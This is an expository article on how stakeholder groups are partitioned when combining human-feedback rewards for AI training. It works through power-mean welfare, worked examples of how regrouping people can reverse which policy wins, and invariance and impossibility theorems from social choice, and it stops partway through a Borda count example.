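# Who defines the stakeholder groups whose rewards an AI system aggregates

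## From many people's rewards to one training objective

In the training of AI systems, a stakeholder group is a set of people whose preferences a developer summarises in a single score. Developers who want a chatbot to suit many people who disagree can sort them into groups, score how well a candidate behaviour serves each group, and combine the scores into one number that training then increases. The approach borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Most of the research concerns large language models, and much of it is about how to combine the scores, such as whether to favour the average or the group that does worst. Researchers usually take the groups as given.

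### Rewards, policies and disagreement

The scores come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process, and other AI models supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, but according to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

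Most of this work turns choices into numerical rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$ under the model. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-reward answer 73 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the predictions.

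What training selects is a policy: a rule for how the model responds. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, define it as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. A policy's reward for a person is how well its responses score on that person's own reward function, averaged over prompts. (Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The penalty is the same whoever belongs to which group.)

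A developer could avoid the disagreement by giving each person a separate policy, as much research on personalisation does, but this is not always practical. Xiong and Singh point out that training a model for every group is expensive. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a federal government that wants a single system for all its citizens, where adopting two would come close to splitting the country. Some behaviour also affects people other than the user. For example, a rule about which requests to refuse may matter just as much to a bystander.

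One policy often has to serve people who want different things, and a plain reward model handles this badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a reward model fitted to comparisons from one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. The model rates the two styles about equally, which satisfies neither user. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe a population in which half the people assign rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to answers A, B and C, and the other half assign 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, every pair splits evenly, so the reward model gives all three answers the same score, and a tie-break may pick an answer worth 1 to one half and 0 to the other. If a separate reward is fitted to each half, B stands out as the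 compromise for anyone who cares how the worse-off half does, because it gives both halves ½.

When groups differ in size, training tends to favor the larger one. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fits an average of the sub-populations' preferences, weighted by their shares of the feedback. They also derive a lower bound on the distance between the fitted reward and a sub-population's own reward, and this bound rises as the sub-population's share shrinks. In their test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted concision. The trained model wrote highly positive text and ignored concision completely, though nobody had chosen to favor the majority as a principle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise argues that pooled labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors amount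 to an implicit aggregation rule, and that the result is not society's preferences.

### The two-step objective

Grouping makes the aggregation explicit. Write $r_i$ for a policy's reward to person $i$, and let group $k$ have $n_k$ members. Step one replaces the members of each group by their ordinary average, the within-group average:

$$u_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} r_i$$

Step two combines the groups with a power mean, which is an average with an exponent $p$:

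$$W = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, u_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to one, and all rewards are positive. Training then looks for the policy with the highest $W$.

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary weighted average, the utilitarian rule. Lower exponents give more weight to groups that the policy serves badly. At $p = 0$ the formula as written breaks down, since it asks for a power of one over zero, and its limit takes over: the geometric mean $\prod_k u_k^{w_k}$, or Nash welfare. As $p$ falls without bound only the worst-off group counts, and maximising $W$ becomes max-min. Suppose two groups carry equal weight and a developer can choose among three policies:

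| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average (p = 1) | Nash (p = 0) | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16 | 1 | 8.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

X scores highest on the average, Y on Nash welfare and Z on max-min. The choice of exponent therefore matters a great deal, and Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in it can sometimes produce very different policies.

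The table also shows a problem with the whole family, which is that the results can depend on where the zero point of the reward scale is set. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to all six rewards would not change anyone's choices. But it would make Nash welfare favour X, with 16.9 against 16.3 for Y. Zhong and colleagues, who add a constant to keep their rewards positive, concede that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. Measuring the effect of a change of grouping therefore requires keeping the zero point fixed.

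Researchers have used this family in several forms. Zhong and colleagues analyse the average, Nash welfare and max-min, with equal weights. Xiong and Singh allow unequal weights and any exponent up to 1, and they also let each group set its own weights on objectives such as safety and helpfulness. Chakraborty and colleagues use max-min over groups. *APPA* (2026) combines one reward per group into a single training reward, and during training it shifts the weights towards groups the model has so far served poorly.

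Power means are usually defended with axioms. Kim and colleagues note that only power means satisfy a short list of conditions that includes monotonicity (a gain to one party never lowers the score), symmetry (swapping two parties' rewards changes nothing) and independence of scale. The economist John Harsanyi gave an older argument for $p = 1$, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates for RLHF. Social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is.

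Harsanyi aggregates over individual people. In the RLHF papers, the parties can also be groups. Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be an individual or a stakeholder group, while Kim and colleagues mention the demographics of a democracy, the stakeholders in a company, or abstract differences in values. When the parties are groups, symmetry guarantees equal treatment of the groups, and their members count only through the within-group average. One person's gain cancels another's equal loss if both belong to the same group of fixed size, but generally not if they belong to different groups and $p$ is below 1. The choice of group boundaries therefore partly determines how one person's gain is weighed against another's loss, which readers of the formula would expect $p$ to determine.

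### Why group people at all

One option is to include every person's reward in the training objective. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe such a set-up, with one reward per stakeholder, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that it is hard to run because most existing algorithms that handle several rewards are efficient only for a small number of them, and most studies use only two to four.

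Data are probably the bigger obstacle. Human comparisons are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around half a million dollars), and each person supplies few of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tested ways of grouping 30 users who had each given 50 pieces of feedback. Methods that fitted each user separately before grouping them relied on individual estimates, which were unreliable with so little data. Pooling feedback within clusters, and revising the clusters as the fit improved, gave more stable groups. People who judged different prompts are also hard to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents its Community Alignment dataset as the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt. The overlap consists of 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people.

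Pooling rewards within a group loses nothing if its members agree. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) assumes that all users in a cluster share exactly the same preferences, so the cluster's average reward equals each member's own. Demographic groups seldom meet this assumption. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that variation within such a group can be substantial.

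Anonymity and law also give developers reasons to fit rewards to groups rather than individuals. A reward function fitted to one person's choices is a profile of that person, whereas a group reward needs only a group label on each comparison. Anti-discrimination law already defines some categories, such as sex, race and religion, and a company that expects to answer for how its system treats them has a reason to group its rewards the same way.

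Concern for minorities motivated Chakraborty and colleagues. A group that makes up five per cent of the people has five per cent of the weight in an average over persons, but it can decide the outcome under max-min if somebody has recognised it as a group. This protection is weaker when data are thin. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that max-min training does poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. They learned traits that the groups' judgements have in common rather than a separate reward model for each group, which raised win rates by up to 20 per cent.

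### Drawing a partition

A partition divides the people counted into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. "Men" and "women under 30" are not a partition because they leave out women aged 30 and over. "Women" and "people under 30" leave out men aged 30 and over, and they also overlap, since women under 30 belong to both. Wu and Bodhwani point out that overlapping groups cannot simply go into the same weighted formula.

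Three other choices are easily confused with the partition: who counts at all, the exponent $p$, and the weighting scheme. Conitzer and colleagues treat who counts as a separate question from how to combine the answers, and observe that developers have recruited their judges through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. A person whom nobody asked is in no group, however carefully someone draws the groups. Under size weights, each group counts by its number of members ($w_k = n_k/n$, with $n$ people in all), and under equal weights, each of $K$ groups counts the same ($w_k = 1/K$). *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compares weighted, equally weighted and inversely weighted groups, and separately varies whether the method picks a new demographic attribute for each question or uses a fixed list. Isolating the effect of the partition requires holding the people, the exponent, the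 weighting scheme and the rewards constant and moving only the boundaries.

Whoever draws those boundaries has to choose an attribute, where to cut it, and how finely to divide people. Kim and colleagues report the effects of the same three health-programme policies once by education bracket and once by age bracket, and either attribute could have defined the groups. An attribute like age also needs cut-points, and the data don't determine whether a group should end at 29 or 34. Wu and Bodhwani stress that each further division leaves fewer observations per group. Splitting a sample of 1,000 people by five age bands, two sexes and six religions gives 60 cells with an average of about 17 people each, and some cells will have fewer because people won't be spread evenly.

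*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) gives an unusually explicit rule for placing borderline users. A user joins the group whose model best predicts their past choices, unless that model fits them worse than their own model by more than a set tolerance. If no group qualifies, the user stays alone. The tolerance grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, so a person with unusual tastes will tend to drop out of every group as evidence builds up. The researchers tune the tolerance, which affects how many people end up as groups of one.

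Finally, some people fit no category or decline to state one. Since a partition has to place everyone, they are usually put in an "other" group, whose average may not describe any of its members. Under equal weights, that group counts as much as any named one. Dropping these people would change who is counted, not just how people are grouped.

None of these decisions changes anyone's preferences, yet Wu and Bodhwani note that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as "externally specified", which is reasonable in a theorem, but in practice somebody has to specify them. It could be the developer who sets up the training run, an auditor or regulator who decides which categories matter, or the participants, if their own votes determine the groups. Who makes these choices, and how much can they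 achieve by them?

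## How redrawing the groups changes which policy wins

In this example, policy X gives four people, a, b, c and d, rewards of 90, 10, 50 and 50, and policy Y gives each of them 47. The developer takes the arithmetic mean of the rewards within each group, then combines the group means by Nash welfare ($p = 0$), weighting each group by its size. Only the partition of people into groups changes.

### Four people, fifteen partitions

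Y scores 47 however the developer groups people, because it gives everyone the same reward. X's score depends on the grouping. With the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, both groups average 50 under X, so the geometric mean is 50 and X wins. If b and c swap places, the groups {a, c} and {b, d} average 70 and 30, so X scores $\sqrt{70 \cdot 30} \approx 45.8$ and Y wins. Both partitions have two groups of two people, so checking the number and size of the groups would not distinguish them.

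There are 15 ways to partition four people:

| Partition | X's group averages | X's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | 50 | 50 | X |
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 50, 50 | 50 | X |
| {a, b}, {c}, {d} | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | X |
| {a, b, c}, {d} or {a, b, d}, {c} | 50, 50 | 50 | X |
| {b, c, d}, {a} | 36.7, 90 | 45.9 | Y |
| {a, c}, {b, d} or {a, d}, {b, c} | 70, 30 | 45.8 | Y |
| {b, c}, {a}, {d} or {b, d}, {a}, {c} | 30, 90, 50 | 44.9 | Y |
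| {a, c, d}, {b} | 63.3, 10 | 39.9 | Y |
| {a, c}, {b}, {d} or {a, d}, {b}, {c} | 70, 10, 50 | 39.6 | Y |
| {c, d}, {a}, {b} | 50, 90, 10 | 38.7 | Y |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 90, 10, 50, 50 | 38.7 | Y |

X wins only in the five groupings that put a and b together. Under X, a gets 40 points more than the average of 50 and b gets 40 less, so these differences cancel out when a and b share a group. Adding c or d to that group doesn't change its average, since both get 50. When a and b are in different groups, one group's average is above 50 and another's is below, and this gap lowers Nash welfare by more than X's three-point lead on the ordinary average raises it.

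Person b has the most at stake, getting 10 under X and 47 under Y. The developer chose $p = 0$ to give extra weight to people like b, but the formula uses only the average reward of b's group.

### Merging never lowers the score

The pattern holds for any number of people and any exponent below 1, as long as the weights are size weights. Suppose the developer merges groups $j$ and $k$. The merged group has weight $w_j + w_k$, and its average is

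$$\bar u = \frac{w_j u_j + w_k u_k}{w_j + w_k}$$

No other term in $W$ changes. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the function $u^p$ is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. Jensen's inequality then applies: a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function's values. Therefore

$$(w_j + w_k)\,\bar u^{\,p} \;\ge\; w_j u_j^{\,p} + w_k u_k^{\,p}$$

so the sum inside $W$ cannot fall, and neither can $W$. At $p = 0$ the same argument works with the logarithm, which is also concave. For negative $p$ the function $u^p$ is convex, which turns the inequality round, but $W$ then raises the sum to the negative power $1/p$, which turns it round again. So merging never lowers $W$, and splitting, which is the same step backwards, never raises it. For any finite exponent below 1, $W$ stays the same only if the two groups already had equal averages. The rule also holds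 for max-min, because the average of two numbers is never below the smaller one.

Any partition can be reached by starting with everyone alone and merging, and further merging ends with a single group. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score:

$$M_p(r_1, \dots, r_n) \;\le\; W \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

Here $M_p$ is the power mean taken over individual people. For X, the bounds are 38.7 and 50. Reassigning people to different groups can raise or lower a policy's score. For example, swapping b and c lowered X's score, and swapping them back would raise it.

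Merging groups raises each policy's score or leaves it unchanged. The winner changes when another policy gains enough to overtake it. Because merging alone can raise a score, scores under different partitions are not comparable. A developer who reports that X has improved from 38.7 to 50 may only have merged some groups.

People often merge groups for innocent reasons. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies models that developers steer towards the opinions of particular groups. The researchers needed groups large enough to have a stable most common answer, so they dropped some and merged others, leaving 13. In a two-step objective with size weights, merging groups can raise a policy's score but never lower it, whatever the motive.

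### The same rule in the study of inequality

Economists encountered this problem well before AI developers did. In *Spatial Decomposition of Inequality*, Shorrocks and Wan (2004) divide a country's income inequality into inequality within regions and inequality between them. The between-region part is the inequality that would remain if everybody earned the mean income of their region. They prove that combining two regions never increases this part. It ranges from zero, when the whole country is one region, to total inequality, when each person is a separate region.

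At $p = 0$ the correspondence is exact. One of their measures, the mean log deviation, is the average of $\log(\mu / y_i)$ over all people, where $y_i$ is a person's income and $\mu$ the mean. If rewards take the place of incomes and $B$ stands for the between-group part, the formula for $W$ rearranges to

$$W = \mu\, e^{-B}$$

So Nash welfare with size weights is the average reward, reduced for inequality between groups but not for inequality within them. Policy X has an average of 50 and total inequality of 0.255. Y has an average of 47 and no inequality, so X loses once more than $\log(50/47) \approx 0.062$ of its inequality, about a quarter of the total, is between groups. The between-group amount is 0.087 with the groups {a, c} and {b, d}, so Y wins, and zero with {a, b} and {c, d}, so X wins.

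Real categories often leave most inequality inside the groups. Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, find that differences between racial groups account for 8 per cent of income inequality in the United States, 16 per cent in Brazil and 38 per cent in South Africa. They also cite an estimate that differences between 1,248 communities in Madagascar account for only about 25 per cent of inequality there. One very large group limits inequality between groups, even if every other person is counted as a separate group. Elbers and colleagues calculate that when one group holds 70 per cent of the people in a distribution with total inequality of 0.5, between-group inequality cannot exceed 0.373.

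These figures measure living standards, and chatbot rewards may behave differently. But if rewards followed a similar pattern, a developer who chose $p = 0$ out of concern for the badly off, and then grouped people by race, would get a result much closer to the ordinary average than they would expect from the exponent. The first step would already have removed most of the inequality that $p = 0$ should penalise.

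### When no partition can reverse a comparison

The two bounds give a simple test. If X's score person by person is higher than Y's ordinary average,

$$M_p(r^X) > M_1(r^Y)$$

then X wins under every partition, because X's lowest possible score is above Y's highest. In the example X fails the test at $p = 0$, with 38.7 against 47. At $p = 0.7$ X passes narrowly, with 47.05, and since a power mean never falls as its exponent rises, X wins under all 15 partitions for any exponent from 0.7 up to 1.

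The ordinary average is the score when everyone is in one group, and the person-by-person power mean is the score when each person is a separate group. If these two scores rank the policies differently, as they do for X and Y at $p = 0$, the winner depends on how people are grouped.

Neither test settles every case. Suppose policy S gives the four people 70, 70, 30 and 30, and policy T gives them 80, 18, 80 and 18. S wins with everyone in one group (50 against 49) and with each person in a separate group (45.8 against 37.9). But with the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, T wins by 49 to 45.8, because both groups average 49 under T, while they average 70 and 30 under S. Checking only the two extreme partitions, as a developer might well do for a robustness check, would miss this reversal.

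When the gaps between group averages are small relative to the overall average $\mu$, an approximation shows how much a partition can do:

$$W \approx \mu - (1-p)\,\frac{V_B}{2\mu}$$

where $V_B$ is the variance of the group averages, weighted by group size. The choice of partition matters less when $p$ is close to 1 or when a policy serves everyone about equally well. It also matters less when $\mu$ is large, so the zero point of the reward scale has an effect here too. If the developer added 100 points to every reward, X would score 147.3 person by person against Y's 147, and would win under all 15 partitions. Whoever sets that constant therefore also influences how much power the person drawing the groups will have.

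### Equal weights

At $p = 1$ with size weights, the two bounds coincide and the partition does nothing. A group's weight $n_k/n$ cancels the $1/n_k$ in its average, so each person counts for $1/n$ wherever they are placed. (Partition invariance at other exponents requires a particular match between the two steps of the objective.)

Equal weights remove this cancellation. With $K$ groups, a member of group $k$ has a weight of

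$$\frac{1}{K\,n_k}$$

which depends on how many groups there are and how many people share one's own. Suppose sixty people want policy A and forty want policy B, and each person has a reward of 1 from the policy they want and 0 from the other. With one group for each side, A and B both score one half, so they tie even though A has twenty more supporters. Now the developer splits the forty into two groups of twenty. B satisfies two groups out of three and scores two thirds, and A scores one third. Each supporter of B now has a weight of 1/60, three times the 1/180 of a supporter of A.

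Nobody's reward changed, and the exponent is 1, so averages concealing a gap did not cause this result. The forty agree completely, and the developer could have split them alphabetically. Under size weights, splitting lowers the score as a general rule, but that rule does not hold here, since splitting the sixty instead would have given A two thirds. If every group contains supporters of only one policy, a policy's score is the share of groups that support it. Two dissenters among a hundred people could get two thirds for their policy if each had their own group and the other 98 shared one.

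Published methods allow this. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) defines the power mean with and without weights, and the unweighted version counts every group equally. Zhong and colleagues call their equal weights a modelling and normative choice. Equal weights are the same as size weights if each party is one person, but if the parties are stakeholder groups, their objective as written is open to the sixty-and-forty problem. *Demographic Pluralism* reports one result for the variant without demographic groups and three for each of the others, because that variant has no group weights to choose.

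A known safeguard against duplicates does not help when a developer splits a group whose members agree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts the voting-theory principle that adding a copy of an existing candidate should not change the winner. For RLHF, it requires that adding near-copies of existing answers should not significantly change the fitted reward function. Splitting a group duplicates parties, not answers, so an algorithm could meet this requirement and still give B its two thirds.

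### Max-min makes both problems worse

The within-group average can make a much larger difference under max-min than at $p = 0$. In the four-person example, X's score ranges from 38.7 to 50 at $p = 0$. Under max-min, it ranges from 10, when b is alone in a group, to 50, when a and b share a group.

Size weights also stop offering any protection. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that shows why. They use a power-mean objective over individuals, with weights that can favour a chosen subgroup, to decide whose preferences to spend a limited budget of human labels on. If exactly one allocation of the budget gives the worst-served person the best possible result, then for every sufficiently negative exponent that allocation is the unique winner under both the favouring weights and equal weights. The same reasoning applies to groups, so at max-min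 the group with the lowest average counts the same whether it contains one person or a million.

In the sixty-and-forty example, the developer can change which policy wins by moving one person into a separate group. Suppose each person now gets 0.1 instead of 0 from the policy they don't want, so that Nash welfare is defined. With all hundred people in one group, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.46 under any exponent. If the developer then puts one supporter of B in a group of their own, the scores at $p = 0$ with size weights barely change, to 0.634 for A and 0.458 for B. Under max-min, A's score drops to 0.1, the lone supporter's reward from A, while B scores 0.455 and wins.

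The same sensitivity lets max-min protect minorities. In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, one user group supplied twice as much training data as the other. With a single reward model, the smaller group's win rate was 48.9 per cent. Max-min training raised it to 55.6 per cent, but merging the two groups would undo this gain.

Noise makes this harder to control. Mukherjee and colleagues show that max-min training needs extra data to identify which group is worst off, and that this is hardest when another group is nearly as badly off. Splitting a fairly uniform group creates this situation, because the subgroups have similar averages and each average comes from fewer people. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low. A developer who splits groups finely and then applies max-min may therefore end up training for whichever group's sample happened to understate its rewards.

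### How much room there is to search

The number of ways to divide people into groups grows quickly as the number of people increases. NIST's *Set Partitions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, lists 15 for four people and 115,975 for ten. OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives about 52 trillion for twenty.

No developer could justify most of these groupings in public, since they follow no recognisable attribute. But the same count applies to categories. Ten religions or ten regions can be combined into broader groups in 115,975 ways without moving any individual from one category to another. Ordered categories leave less freedom. If only neighbouring age bands can be joined, ten bands give 512 possible partitions, because each of the nine boundaries can be kept or removed. A developer still has many partitions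 to try, and needs only one that favours the preferred policy and sounds reasonable.

The developer doesn't have to try groupings at random either. Elbers and colleagues ask how large between-group inequality could be if the number and sizes of the groups were fixed. It is largest when the groups' income ranges don't overlap, with the lowest incomes in one group, the next lowest in another, and so on. At $p = 0$, the same method works for making X lose to a policy like Y. The developer ranks people by their reward under X and cuts the list into groups of the required sizes, trying the different orders of the sizes if they are unequal. With two groups of two, this puts b with c or d and gives the 45.8 in the table. To make X look good, the developer would instead form groups that mix people who do well under X with people who do badly. Elbers and colleagues imagine a politician who searches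 for the definition of groups that separates incomes most clearly, though to tailor policies and messages rather than to rig a score.

Someone searching in this way needs to know the rewards, or at least the average reward in each small category, before choosing the groups. A developer who has already collected labelled comparisons can estimate these rewards.

If every person gets more from X than from Y, redrawing the groups cannot change the winner, because every possible group has a higher average under X, and X wins with any exponent and any positive weights. Even one person who disagrees can remove this guarantee. Suppose 99 people get 90 from X and 50 from Y, while one person gets 40 from X and 45 from Y. With everyone in one group, X wins by 89.5 to 49.95. Under max-min, with the one person who prefers Y in a separate group, Y wins by 45 to 40.

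## When the grouping cannot matter: invariance and impossibility theorems

A developer can rule out these effects by choosing a partition-invariant objective, meaning one that gives a policy the same score under every partition, for any number of people and any rewards. Whoever draws the groups then has no influence on which policy wins. Because one partition puts everybody in a single group, the score must equal what the within-group step would give for the whole population.

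### Matching the two steps

The two-step objective lacks this property at exponents below 1 because only its second step uses the exponent. If the developer uses the same exponent $p$ in both steps and keeps size weights, the objective becomes invariant. The proof takes two lines:

$$u_k^{\,p} = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} r_i^{\,p}$$

$$W^{\,p} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k^{\,p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^{\,p}$$

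The group sizes cancel, so $W$ is the power mean over individual people, however they are grouped. At $p = 0$ the same argument works with logarithms. Under max-min, each group's value is its lowest reward, and the lowest of these values is the lowest reward overall.

In the four-person example, the groups {a, b} and {c, d} now have geometric means of 30 and 50 under policy X, while {a, c} and {b, d} have 67.1 and 22.4. Both pairs combine to 38.7, so Y wins with 47 under every partition.

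Size weights are essential because, under equal weights, splitting the forty supporters of policy B would still turn a tie into a win. With the matched exponent, the developer also needs to know how rewards vary within each group, because a group's ordinary average is no longer enough. Rewards of 90 and 10 have the same average as rewards of 50 and 50, but their geometric mean is 30 rather than 50.

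### Which averages qualify

Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently worked out in 1930 which averages have this property, and Bruno de Finetti gave a version in 1931. Their theorem concerns a family of averages, one for each number of people. Each average must lie between the lowest and highest values, ignore the order of the values, and rise whenever one value rises and the others stay the same. The family must also satisfy the replacement axiom: replacing some people's values with the average of those values leaves the overall average unchanged. Applying this axiom to each group in turn gives partition invariance with size weights, since a group of five with an average of 40 enters the second step as five people with 40 each.

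In every family that meets these conditions, the average $M$ of the rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$ satisfies

$$\varphi(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi(r_i)$$

for some continuous, strictly monotone function $\varphi$. In words, the developer transforms each person's reward, takes the ordinary average, and transforms back. Mathematicians call the result a quasi-arithmetic mean. The original theorem also assumed that the averages are continuous, but Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, prove that continuity follows from the other conditions.

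*Axiomatic characterisation of generalized ψ-estimators* (2024) lists the standard cases: $\varphi(x) = x$ gives the arithmetic mean, $\log x$ the geometric mean and $-1/x$ the harmonic mean. All three are power means. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) singles out power means from the rest of the family by adding the condition that multiplying every value by the same positive number multiplies the average by that number.

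Some familiar summaries, such as the median, depend on the grouping. Suppose nine people have rewards from 1 to 9, with a median of 5. If the developer groups them as {1, 2, 9}, {3, 4, 8} and {5, 6, 7}, the group medians are 2, 4 and 6, and the median of those is 4. Max-min falls outside the theorem for a different reason, which is that raising the reward of someone who isn't worst off leaves the minimum unchanged. Max-min is still invariant to the grouping.

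The theorem leaves the choice of $\varphi$ open, and the choice matters because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward scale. According to *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009), the arithmetic mean is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that is meaningful when both the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If only the zero is arbitrary, a developer can also use $\varphi(x) = -e^{-cx}$ with a positive constant $c$. The resulting average gives extra weight to the badly off, and adding 100 points to every reward adds 100 to every policy's score. A developer who trusts the unit can therefore give the badly off this extra weight while keeping partition invariance, and a shared shift of the zero won't change how policies rank.

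Economists reached a similar result in population ethics, where the number of people can vary. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, describes the "population substitution principle" of Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson as the replacement axiom for rankings of utility vectors. The principle lets an evaluator give everyone in a subgroup the subgroup's representative utility without changing the overall judgement. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, derive a class of criteria called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. These criteria transform each person's utility, subtract a fixed amount, and add up the results. The fixed amount corresponds to the critical level, the utility at which an extra person makes the total neither better nor worse. When the list of people is fixed, the total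 subtracted is the same for every policy, so the criteria rank policies just as a quasi-arithmetic mean does.

### When each person casts a vote

Many consultations produce votes rather than rewards. Regional panels might each choose a policy by majority vote, and a central body then counts the panels' choices. The result can depend on how people are grouped, even if each panel's choice is weighted by its size. Suppose four of nine people vote for A and five for B, so B would win a direct vote. If two panels each contain two supporters of A and one of B, and the third contains three supporters of B, A wins two panels and beats B by a weighted count of six to three.

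Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, asked which voting rules avoid this problem. His condition, representative consistency, requires a rule to give the same outcome when every member's vote is replaced with the winner the rule selects in their district. This is the replacement axiom applied to votes instead of numbers.

Chambers adds two modest requirements: unanimity (if everyone votes for the same option, it wins) and anonymity (it doesn't matter who cast which vote). With a finite number of options, only what he calls partial priority rules satisfy all three. Such a rule has a fixed order of priority among the options, and a single vote for a high-priority option blocks the options below it. For example, if strict policies have priority over permissive ones, the strictest policy that anyone votes for wins, even if it gets only one vote. The order can also leave two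 options unranked against each other, in which case votes for both may produce a fallback option that nobody voted for.

*An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers 2005, a working paper published as a journal article in 2009) shows that numbers of votes stop mattering because there are too few possible outcomes. Take any two options, x and y, and consider the populations in which each gets at least one vote. Either the outcome is the same for all of these populations, or every different share of votes for x leads to a different outcome. Suppose two populations of equal size have different shares of votes for x but the same winner, z. Combining copies of them must also give z, so z wins at every share in between. Adding the same new voters to both must again give both the same winner, since each original population enters the count only as a block of votes for z. But the new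 voters can move one population's share past any supposed boundary while the other's stays inside it, so the range of shares at which z wins can't have a boundary. With finitely many options, the shares can't all have different outcomes, so the outcome must be the same for all of these populations.

One way to avoid the impossibility is to allow more outcomes. In a choice between two policies, the outcome could be the probability of using policy A, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Chambers calls a rule quasi-proportional if it takes a quasi-arithmetic mean of such numbers. By the theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, these are exactly the rules that satisfy unanimity, anonymity, representative consistency, continuity and strict monotonicity. The simplest is the ordinary average, under which 60 per cent support gives A a probability of 60 per cent.

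A rule of this kind can also come arbitrarily close to majority rule if the number of voters has an upper limit. In one version of Chambers's construction, 60 per cent support gives A a probability of 99.2 per cent and 40 per cent support gives it 0.8 per cent, however the districts are drawn. But the districts must report their results precisely. A district with 90 per cent support for A reports 0.998, and one with 30 per cent reports 0.006, so the decimals still encode the district's exact vote share. If an official rounds these reports to 1 and 0, only the winner in each district counts, and gerrymandering becomes possible again.

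Chambers worries that it would be hard to find a politician willing to vote for a lottery. This problem doesn't arise for a language model, since its policy is already a probability distribution over responses. But the approximation to majority rule works only for two options. For three or more, Chambers cites a theorem that leaves only the ordinary average, provided that an option never loses probability when every voter supports it at least as much as before.

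Using one rule inside the groups and another between them does not help much either. Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, allow this, with a second-stage rule that receives only the district winners, not the districts' sizes. They require that a district always elects a candidate whom all its voters support. If regrouping voters never changes the winner, then either the same candidate wins whatever the votes are, or any one voter can overturn an otherwise unanimous result. If the requirement applies only to one-voter districts, a further type of rule becomes possible for two candidates, which decides the election by whether a candidate has an odd or even number of votes.

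### When each person ranks the options

A ranking contains more information than a vote, so it might seem to leave more room for a fair and invariant rule. Mori shows that it leaves none once there are four options. He considers rules that turn any finite set of people's rankings, with ties allowed, into a ranking for the whole set, and he asks for four properties:

- Representative consistency. If every member of a group adopts the group's combined ranking, the overall ranking stays the same, for every partition.
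- Weak Pareto. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- Anonymity. Only the rankings matter, and not who holds them.
- Neutrality. No option has a built-in advantage, so swapping the names of two options in everybody's ranking swaps them in the result and changes nothing else.

No rule satisfies all four conditions when there are at least four options and no upper limit on the number of people. Any three are compatible. For example, a fixed hierarchy of dictators violates only anonymity, and a rule that always declares a complete tie violates only weak Pareto.

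The Borda count violates only representative consistency, and an example with three people is enough to show the violation. Each person gives an option one point for itself and one for every other option they do not rank above it. Suppose the options are x, y and z. Ann ranks x first and is indifferent between y and z, so x gets 3 points from her and the others get 2 each. Bea is indifferent between all three, so she gives each of them 3. Cal ranks y first and is indifferent between x and z, so y gets 3 points from Cal and the others get 2 each.

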